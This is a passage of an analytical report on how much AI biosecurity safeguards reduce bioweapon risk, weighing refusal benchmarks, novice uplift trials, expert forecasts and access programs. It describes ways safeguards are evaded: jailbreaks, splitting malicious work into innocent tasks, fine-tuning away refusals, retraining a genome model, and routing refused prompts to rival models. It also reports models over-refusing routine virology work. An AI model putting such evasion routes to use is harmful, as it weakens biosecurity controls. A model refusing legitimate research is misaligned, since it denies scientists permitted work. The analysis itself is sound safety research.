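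The two teams also disagree about what counts as legitimate. BioTIER's middle set covers methods such as general virus engineering, which many virologists use at work. BioTIER counts a refusal of these prompts as a success because it treats the user as an unverified member of the public, but a virologist would call the same refusal an error. SecureBio's description of over-refusal as a minority problem is therefore true of questions that anybody might ask, but it is little guide to how often models refuse virologists' everyday requests. Wintermute and colleagues take a broader view of what is legitimate, though they warn that their routine tasks aren't "perfectly safe", and a developer might reasonably decline some of them for an unknown user.

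The benchmarks also represent different attackers. BioTIER is closer to what a novice would ask plainly, and the BioSecBench-Refusal threats are closer to what someone would submit if they were skilled enough to prepare a sequence file and disguise its purpose. A safeguard might be a real obstacle to the novice but not to the skilled attacker, which would make it partial protection.

Wintermute and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they examined the biology. They told the agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and had them decide whether to accept it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the threats, compared with 13 percent when they were given only the task. The gain was small, and the sample was also small because the filters had already blocked so many runs.

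### What a refusal score leaves out

Many replies fall between a refusal and a full answer. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often gave partial, hedged help with the study's riskiest prompts. How strong a safeguard looks then depends on whether the grader counts such replies as refusals or answers, but what matters is which facts the user received. Mahato (2026) makes this objection to refusal rates in general in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, and he tried to build automatic checkers to verify what a delivered answer still contained. None of the checkers that judged several criteria at once met the standard he had set in advance. He concludes that his evidence shows the systems are somewhat selective in what they block, but does not show that they reduce biological risk.

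Both large benchmarks also leave out people who actively try to get around a refusal. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the estimated cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between developers. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not fail, though FAR.AI cautions that this doesn't guarantee their security.

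### What the novice study can show

One way to see how safeguards affect people is to watch beginners use an AI model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on hard biology questions, some with AI models and some with only the internet, for up to 13 hours on the longest task. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

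People have quoted the study mostly for another number, the 89.6 percent of participants with AI access who, according to its abstract, reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The claim in the body of the paper is weaker, that 89.6 percent gave no indication of difficulty. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph of reflections. The suggested topics included where they had got stuck and when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none mentioned safeguards or refusals. Software that included AI models then labeled the notes and marked 10.4 percent as showing "jailbreak difficulty". The 89.6 percent is the remainder, which may include people who never met a refusal and people who met several but wrote about something else.

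The labels look unreliable. The software found mentions of AI refusals for 24.7 percent of the group with AI access and 22.1 percent of the group without it, even though the second group had no model to refuse them. The percentages for the AI group fit a total of 77, which is more than the 57 people in the study, so the software may have labeled something other than individual participants.

The choice of models also matters. Participants could switch between several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4. They sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Marshall and colleagues tested the Gemini 2.5 models in 2026 and found that they refused only about 9 to 12 percent of dangerous prompts, so people who used them would have had few refusals to complain about. Some other models were stricter, at least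 on sensitive work. When the researchers gave four models a long virology task without a human user, two refused most or all of it.

Self-report is also a poor way to detect some safeguards. Participants notice refusals, but a novice may not notice when an answer leaves out the important part. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than open refusals. If a developer used that method successfully, the people it misled would report no difficulty.

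The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the notes. They show that the safeguards of 2025 let a great deal of useful help through to beginners who could choose among models, but not that the safeguards failed. The participants were answering exam questions, and a well-designed safeguard might rightly allow many of those. The study's platform logged almost every query, and a count of refusals in those logs, with a record of what people did next, would be better evidence about the safeguards than the 89.6 percent figure. A laboratory trial has examined the separate question of whether better exam answers lead to better laboratory work.

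### Over-refusal and the complaints about Claude Fable 5

Biologists were complaining about refusals before Anthropic launched Fable 5. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who said of using AI for bioengineering in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, so he isn't neutral, but the benchmark's figures for routine tasks make his account plausible.

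Agents make the problem worse, because one refusal can stop a whole project. Suppose an analysis takes 20 steps and a safeguard wrongly refuses 2 percent of steps at random. The chance of at least one refusal is about a third (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Real refusals aren't random, so a researcher whose work involves a named pathogen may be refused every time while a colleague never is. In the LatchBio classifier test, five of the six classifiers blocked a study of a meningitis virus, and four blocked work on a diagnostic test for Ebola.

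The coursework and health questions in the anonymous biologist's complaint about Fable 5 are far from the boundary where BioTIER found most of the wrong refusals. This supports the criticism that the original block was crude. Anthropic defended that crudeness as a tradeoff for an earlier release.

For every 1,000 biology requests that the original classifier diverted, the narrower one from August 2026 would divert about 150, provided that Anthropic's test requests resemble real ones. That is a large gain for biologists, but it only shows how often the classifier diverts harmless requests, not how often it misses dangerous ones. A reviewer would need the share of dangerous requests caught before and after the change to judge whether it reduced protection. If that share held steady, the original classifier's extra diversions had added no protection.

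An ordinary refusal benchmark could also misjudge Fable 5. If the safeguard diverts a request to the weaker Opus 5 and Opus 5 answers it, a grader may record that the safeguard let the request through. To measure the safeguard's effect, a tester would have to compare Opus 5's answer with the one Fable 5 would have given.

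## Estimating how much risk a leaky safeguard removes

Refusal tests count requests, but the risk depends on attackers: how many of them a safeguard stops, and what they do next. A rough estimate needs only two numbers. Let b be the share of attackers whom the safeguard keeps from getting the help they want, and let q be the share of those blocked attackers who then find equally good help elsewhere. Then

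share of AI-added risk removed = b × (1 − q)

An attacker who gets past the safeguard lowers b, and one who switches to an equally good open-weight model raises q. Only the remaining attackers lose the help of AI, and their chance of success falls to what it would be without that help. The three cases below are illustrative, and nobody has measured b or q for a real safeguard in this way.

| Illustrative case | b | q | AI-added risk removed |
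|---|---|---|---|
| Strict safeguard, easy substitution | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 5% |
| Leaky safeguard, hard substitution | 0.50 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Very leaky safeguard, no substitution | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |

The leaky safeguard in the middle row removes about nine times as much risk as the strict one in the first row, although it stops only about half as many attackers. Its developer could also improve it by catching more attackers. That would hardly help the strict safeguard, where raising b from 0.95 to 1 would lift the share of risk removed from 4.75 to 5 percent. If rival developers adopted similar safeguards and q fell to 0.5, the strict safeguard's share would rise to 47.5 percent with no change to the safeguard.

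Substitutes often provide only part of the help the original would have given. If every blocked attacker finds a model that gives half the benefit, the effect on risk is the same as if half of them found a perfect substitute, so q can stand for the average share of the lost help that blocked attackers recover.

Attackers also differ in how much AI helps them, so a headcount is misleading. Suppose 90 novices and 10 trained biologists attempt an attack, and AI adds 0.1 percentage points to each novice's chance of success and 5 points to each biologist's. A safeguard that stops every novice and no biologist has a b of 0.90 by headcount, but it removes only about 15 percent of the AI-added risk (9 points out of 59). A reviewer should weight each attacker by the amount AI adds. The formula also treats the number of attackers as fixed, so it leaves out anyone the safeguard deters from trying. It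 doesn't account for any attention the safeguard diverts from physical controls.

### Why a refusal rate is not b

A safeguard that refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests stops fewer than 98 percent of attackers, because they can ask again. If each try has an independent 98 percent chance of refusal, an attacker's chance of still having no answer after n tries is 0.98ⁿ. After 50 tries, it is 36 percent. If a ban stops each attacker after 10 tries, 82 percent of them get no answer.

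| Refused on each try | No answer after 10 tries | After 50 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

In this example, the ban more than doubles b without improving the classifier, but only if new accounts are hard to get. An attacker who can open four more accounts has 50 tries again, and b drops back to 36 percent.

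These figures are for an attacker who needs a single answer. Someone who needs 40 separate answers, each with the same 2 percent chance per try, would need about 2,000 tries on average, or about 200 accounts at 10 tries each. A refusal rate that is a weak barrier to one question can therefore be a strong barrier to a long project, unless the attacker has a universal jailbreak.

### When failures come together

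Real tries aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. A classifier that recognizes a topic may block the fiftieth rewording as reliably as the first. In the extreme case, a safeguard always refuses 98 percent of attackers and never refuses the other 2 percent, perhaps because they know a trick. A test of single requests would again find a refusal rate of 98 percent, but b would stay at 98 percent however often people tried. Lasting differences between attackers can only raise b above the independent estimate, so with 50 tries b would be between 36 and 98 percent.

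Learning, by contrast, lowers b. Each refusal gives a careful user a hint about which wording triggered it, so later tries are more likely to succeed, and b can end up below 36 percent. Attackers can also learn from working methods that strangers post online. To measure b, a reviewer therefore needs records of whole attempts by persistent people, because single prompts, even thousands of them, can't show how the odds change from one try to the next.

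The same problem affects layered defenses. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) agreed on the value of layering, including safeguards and access controls on AI models as well as DNA synthesis screening. The combined miss rate of two layers is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate among attackers who got past the first. If each layer alone misses 10 percent of attackers and their failures are independent, 1 percent get past both. If the same trick defeats both layers, 10 percent get past, and the second layer adds nothing. If the second layer misses 40 percent of those who got past the first, the combined miss rate is 4 percent.

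Refusal training and a classifier are likely to fail together if both react to alarming words, because an innocent-sounding request can slip past both. DNA synthesis screening is less likely to fail together with a safeguard on the model, because rewording a question does not defeat the screening. The two can still fail together, because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past each of them, and because a model whose safeguard has failed may help the attacker evade the screening. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists help with circumventing DNA screening among the abilities that would make a future AI system dangerous.

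### Counting an attacker's time

Clymer and colleagues estimate the effect of safeguards without using a refusal rate. Their example safety case, in which an imaginary company measures how long testers need to extract harmful answers, also contains an "uplift model" that turns those hours into risk. It starts from four quantities that experts have to estimate:

- a, the number of attempts per year
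- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), how the time that attackers are willing to spend is distributed
- p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it

The yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The company calculates R with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one, changing only the success curve p(t). The protected risk minus the no-assistant risk is the risk the company adds despite its safeguards, and the company compares this figure with its threshold. The share of AI-added risk that the safeguards remove is the unprotected risk minus the protected risk, divided by the unprotected risk minus the no-assistant risk.

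The company derives the protected curve from the unprotected one by adding the time an attacker spends getting around the safeguards. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. If getting around the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days.

In an invented example, a novice attacker needs 40 answers and makes two requests a day, which takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards add 30 days, for a total of 50. Suppose 60 percent of attackers would keep going for 20 days and 15 percent for 50. Suppose also that those who finish have a 2 percent chance of success, and that nobody succeeds without the assistant. The safeguards then reduce the average chance of success per attempt from 1.2 to 0.3 percent. They stop three quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have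 finished, so b is 0.75 even though every request eventually gets an answer.

The result depends heavily on how long attackers would keep trying, which is hard to know. If 40 percent of them would keep trying for 50 days, b would fall to about 0.33. The model's distribution of attackers' persistence comes from surveyed experts, so careful measurement of testers' hours can't make the final estimate more certain than those experts' guesses.

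Daily repairs complicate the measurement too. A real attacker spends most of the project in the laboratory and can use only a few answers a day, so a jailbreak that the developer closes within 24 hours might yield about three useful answers. A tester who found the same jailbreak could run through the whole list of requests in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company update its safeguards during the test after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Without this rule, the test would underestimate safeguards that rely on fast repair.

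The model rests on six assumptions. Novices need at least two weeks to succeed, the number of attempts per year is fixed, attempts are independent, and the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Novices send the protected assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would an unprotected one, and they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can set all of them cautiously, so that errors overstate the risk. Independence is among the harder assumptions to defend, because one published jailbreak cuts the evasion time of every attacker.

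The model doesn't represent substitution separately. A developer could account for it by including rival models in the no-assistant curve, which would then show an attacker's chance of success using everything available except the developer's assistant. Other protections are easier to include. DNA screening would lower the chance of success at every point on the curve, and faster vaccine production would lower D.

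The approach suits slow projects. If a few answers were enough to cause large-scale harm, the time spent evading safeguards would be short and the developer couldn't react before the harm occurred. Clymer and colleagues do not solve that problem.

### How large the AI-added risk is

How much it matters to remove 45 percent of a risk depends on how large the risk is. Righetti's report for the research organization GovAI estimates one part of it, the risk that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out the rest of the plan, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. He then multiplies the result by the likely number of deaths to get the expected damage.

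He puts the chance of such an epidemic without advanced AI help at 0.15 percent a year. He imagines an AI system that raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points and helps them write workable attack plans. With no safeguards, the chance rises to about 1 percent a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If those figures were right, the leaky safeguard in the middle row of the first table would save about 5,400 lives a year on average (45 percent of the 12,000 added deaths), and either of the others would save about 600.

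The figures could easily be wrong. Righetti's 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year, and the lower end equals his central estimate without AI. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, with AI raising the annual risk from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These reviewers had read his estimates first, which may have drawn theirs closer to his.

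Righetti's inputs also indicate which attackers matter most. Multiplied out group by group, his central estimates imply that about two thirds of the AI-added risk comes from people with science or engineering degrees, and little more than a tenth from biologists with laboratory PhDs. On these estimates, a safeguard that stopped graduates but not trained biologists would still remove most of the AI-added risk, unlike the one in the invented example of 90 novices and 10 biologists. Trained biologists account for most of the risk that exists without AI, and no safeguard on an AI model can remove that part. Part of the increase among graduates comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many of them would try if they knew AI had improved their odds.

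### The forecasters' 0.4 percent

The best-known estimate of what safeguards achieve comes from a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent for several hypothetical AI abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening, it fell to 0.4 percent.

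The 1.5 and 0.4 percent figures come from different scenarios, although the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, gives them in an order that suggests a fall from one to the other. The 0.4 percent belongs to a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25 percent before any protective measures and 0.4 percent after them. By simple subtraction, AI added 0.95 points and the measures removed 0.85 of them, or about 89 percent.

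Both the abstract and the institute's summary state this effect only for the measures together, and many different splits between the measures would fit it. If the two measures work independently, model safeguards that remove 80 percent of the AI-added risk and screening that removes about half of the rest would produce it. So would model safeguards that are close to theater, removing only 10 percent, and screening that removes nearly 90 percent of the rest.

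Screening would also hinder attackers who never use AI. Some of the 0.85-point reduction could therefore apply to the original 0.3 percent risk, in which case more AI-added risk would remain than the subtraction suggests. The figures are also medians, and the difference between two medians may not match the reduction a typical expert expected.

The AI safeguards in the scenario were also much stronger than anything one company could provide. The experts were asked to assume that the law required the most advanced models to have closed weights and that developers had protections against jailbreaks. In the formula, this legal requirement keeps q low. The 0.4 percent figure is evidence that experts think a common standard combined with screening would work, but it can't show how much one developer's classifier reduces risk while capable models without safeguards remain available.

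All of these numbers are judgments, and there are few ways to check them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, discusses whether AI-simulated experts could supplement scarce human ones. It calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge and notes that groups of human experts differ so much that even their estimates are an uncertain baseline.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

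A laboratory trial offers a partial check, because it measured how much AI helps beginners with physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

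The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with either a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit.

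So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The result is stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than against any effect at all.

Hong and colleagues state that the models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain the low success rate, and the trial can't show whether they work. Participants may still have met some refusals, because turning off a classifier doesn't undo refusal training, though the harmless tasks gave the models little reason to refuse. The trial comes closer to estimating how much AI adds to a novice's chance of success, which is the most that a safeguard could remove.

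The AI models added few successes among these novices. The statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks. Applied to the 6.6 percent who succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about two extra successes per 100 people. A perfect safeguard could have prevented only those two, assuming nobody found a substitute for the blocked help. At the top of the interval, a ratio of 2.35, there would have been about nine to prevent, and at the bottom there would have been none.

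*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reports that earlier studies, up to 2024, also found no significant increase in risk when they compared AI users with people who had only the internet. In one of them, a RAND experiment, 45 participants planned a biological attack and evaluators scored the plans. Those studies tested plans and information, so the trial adds evidence about the physical work, where written advice may matter less. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models did badly at choosing DNA fragments and reagents, and often gave incorrect sequences that a novice couldn't recognize as wrong.

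The trial is a limited guide to what attackers could do. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they had only eight weeks of half-day sessions and four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could take longer and become better at using it. We can also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

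The trial used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks, and participants never had later models, including those that now have the strictest biology safeguards. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic may be right that Fable 5 could give significant uplift, and if so, its safeguards have more risk to remove than safeguards did in 2025, but a company's assessment is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

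### How forecasters responded to the trial

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, while forecasters with strong track records predicted 8 and 16 percent.

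Most participants in the institute's earlier survey thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Experts thus underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, although they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. The 1.5 percent estimate is conditional on AI matching the top virologists on that test. AI has met the condition, but this doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5 percent, because the experts may have assumed that a model with such scores would be more useful in a laboratory than the trial found.

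Learning the results modestly changed people's estimates of the overall risk. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. These estimates include laboratory accidents, which safeguards against malicious users aren't meant to prevent. The middle half of the original forecasts spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005 to 1 percent.

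If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the annual risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The risk would only roughly double, even though novices with AI were five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, because an attacker still has other obstacles to overcome. If AI accounts for the whole 0.4-point increase, the leaky safeguard with few substitutes would remove about 0.18 points of it, and the strict safeguard with easy substitution about 0.02. Most forecasters expected a much smaller change. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of AI users would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

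## Applying the tests to five safeguards in use

Without measured values of b and q, any verdict on current safeguards has to be based on refusal benchmarks, retraining experiments and developers' own accounts of the misuse they have caught. It also has to specify the setting, because a control that protects a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's servers, may do nothing once people can download the model, and one that stops a beginner may hardly slow a virologist.

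### Refusal training alone

The effect of refusal training alone is easiest to see in open-weight models, because they usually run without the developer's filters. Every open-weight model in BioTIER refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and three of the models that Weidener and colleagues tested almost never refused openly harmful protein-design requests. A developer that tries harder can do better, so results on test 2 vary widely.

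Refusal training also has a weakness that more training examples can't remove. The model relies on what the user types to judge whether a request is legitimate, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* points out that a dishonest user can make all of that up. A user can also hide a project's purpose by dividing it into small pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, gives an example from cybersecurity. Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks. Each new attempt takes such a user very little effort, so refusal training does poorly on test 3.

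*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modest amount of further training reliably undoes such safeguards on a downloaded model. Even training for an innocent purpose can weaken them, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents might remove the protection by accident. Only one person needs the skill to remove it deliberately, because others can then download the altered copy. Outsiders can test an open-weight model freely, but the developer can't repair copies already in circulation, so these safeguards meet only half of test 5.

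On a hosted model, refusal training alone is weak partial protection that deters people who ask plainly and soon give up. On an open-weight model, it is close to theater if the developer cites it as a reason the release is safe, because anyone prepared to spend weeks on a weapon can look for a copy altered to remove the refusals. This assessment would change if independent testers found that novices rarely managed to find or run such a copy.

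### Classifiers on hosted models

Anthropic's biology classifier is meant to keep novices from information that would put known, potentially catastrophic biological weapons within their reach. This purpose is narrow enough to test. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the report that states it also describes trained scientists getting help with novel toxins, and under this purpose those cases don't count as failures. But Anthropic didn't invent the purpose to excuse those cases. In a 2025 document that O'Brien and colleagues quote, the company justified stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 by the possibility that the model could significantly help people with "basic STEM backgrounds".

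Anthropic has since broadened the aim. It says it can no longer rule out that its models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user, so Fable 5's safeguards cover a wide range of dual-use questions. Anthropic says the August 2026 update mainly helps people with everyday health and classroom questions. The company has told scientists that Fable models will continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries, which leaves those researchers with the Opus models. Anthropic doesn't say in any of these statements what miss rate would make it consider the classifier inadequate, so it passes only part of test 1.

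OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a "conservative approach" that puts safety first in dual-use cases, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause some researchers a lot of friction. This approach explains why the company tolerates false alarms, but it gives a reviewer much less to test than specifying an attacker and a kind of weapon would.

Two of the five biology cases in Anthropic's September report show a classifier making a difference. In one, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. If that is right, the classifiers lowered the quality of the help without stopping the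 project, which is partial protection even against an expert.

In the other, less encouraging case, the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the chikungunya grant application. However, the researchers would normally have reached Claude through an unauthorized platform, whose developer had set it up to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. The developer later added a check that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. For these requests b was close to 1, but q may have been too. This is unusually direct evidence that substitution happens in practice, although Anthropic doesn't report how good the other model's answers were.

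Anthropic concludes that its classifiers robustly guard the areas they were designed for. Two cases are weak support for that, particularly since one of them was found because the classifier flagged it. A request that got past the classifier unnoticed would not have become a case. The outside evidence is stronger. AISI found that jailbreaks were taking its experts longer, and FAR.AI's testers did not defeat Fable 5, so the best classifiers do well on tests 3 and 5. Test 2 is harder to judge because the benchmarks give conflicting results on how well safeguards distinguish threats from research.

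A well-defended classifier on a leading hosted model is therefore partial protection against novices, and a much weaker barrier to trained scientists who can use other models. The verdict would get worse if novices with free models did as well as novices with an unprotected Fable 5, or if the August update turned out to let more dangerous requests through. It would improve if rival models became equally strict.

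### Removing dangerous training data

If dangerous material is removed from the training data, even a successful jailbreak reaches a model that never learned it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed about 8 percent of the main training set. For the last phase of training, a less strict version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

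The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of knowledge about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier methods could resist. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to start such training can run it longer. They expect a shortage of good training data to be the greater obstacle. The harmless research material they used comes from a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

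How much filtering protects people depends on where the model runs. Users of a hosted model generally can't retrain it freely, and a classifier can inspect any document they paste in. The developer can also restore the missing knowledge for verified users by connecting the model to a restricted database. With a downloaded model, an attacker can retrain it, supply documents without anyone checking them, and share the result. Filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer, and none of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried held up against retraining and supplied documents together. They add that an attacker who already has the right document has less need of the model, so the weakness to supplied documents matters less than it first appears.

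Still, the filter matters more for the downloadable model, because it may be the only real obstacle left. On a hosted model it is one layer among several, and outsiders can't tell how good that layer is. By 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result. Those developers fail test 5 on this safeguard, even if their filters work well.

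The experiment was limited to small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers stopped training them well short of competitive performance. The tests were multiple-choice quizzes, which are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original version. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, but a quiz still doesn't measure whether a model could guide someone through a project. They also tried teaching the models false biology, much as Zhang and colleagues' remark about wrong answers would suggest. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions.

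Genome models are a harder case because they generate DNA sequences instead of conversation, and methods that teach a chatbot to refuse don't carry over to them easily. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that other researchers later got around this exclusion by training the model further. The altered model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Identifying a variant takes far less capability than designing one, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory then validated.

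Good training data is less likely to be scarce for a genome model, because scientists routinely share virus genomes. Substitute tools are also common. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading AI tools for biology in detail and found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Someone who can use a genome model for serious design work could well be able to retrain it too, so the filter stops few of the people it most needs to stop.

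Data removal is therefore a promising second layer of partial protection on a hosted model, if the developer can show that it was done well. On an open-weight language model, it is partial protection that could end when someone publishes a retrained copy. On an open genome model such as Evo 2, it is weak protection at best, and a developer who called it a solution would be offering security theater. Data removal would rate higher on both kinds of open model if independent teams repeatedly failed to restore the missing abilities in a large, capable model.

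### Verified access for researchers

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model, and only the strictness of the safeguards differs. The general public can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 to people in its trusted access programs. Anthropic is setting up life-sciences access to Mythos-class models with the US government and has enrolled its first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is by invitation only.

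OpenAI has one program for its mainline models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* invites applications from organizations with business agreements and from laboratories at US universities. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reports that Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific are among the vetted customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces a third program for vetted developers of biodefense tools and government partners.

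OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application form for the mainline models, gives the fullest public account of the checks. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization, the authority to apply on its behalf, and research that fits its mission. The organization must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the program. If the organization suspects misuse or unauthorized access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI relies on the applicant's own statements for much of this, though it can ask for documents before approval and at any time afterward.

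An applicant who lies breaks the contract, and OpenAI can then end access without a refund and take legal action. The customer must also cover third-party claims if someone misuses its credentials. A university or a drug company would take those terms seriously. An impostor with a false name and no assets would mostly risk losing the account, unless the deception was also a crime. The impostor's main obstacle is having to pass as a working research organization before getting access.

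That obstacle works better against some attackers than others. Most of the science and engineering graduates who account for most of Righetti's estimate of AI-added risk couldn't point to a biology laboratory with a matching mission. The checks do much less about people who work in one. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. An honest employee can also be a risk. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. Checks on their identities and qualifications would have found nothing wrong. Thieves can also take over a trusted account. In one of the cybercrime cases in the same report, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks.

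Verification is a small burden on the public if developers require it only for sensitive topics. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries, and that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user. The burden would be greater for researchers in countries without recognized certificates, who might get no access at all.

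Verified access behind a strict default is probably partial protection, mainly against people outside the profession. The programs do well on test 1, because they try to separate well-governed laboratories from people with no scientific need. They share the classifiers' weakness on test 4, since a rejected applicant can try a permissive model. There is almost no evidence on test 5. Developers could imitate the undercover airport tests by hiring people to apply under false pretenses and publishing how many got in. A high admission rate would suggest that the safeguard is closer to theater.

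### Account monitoring and bans

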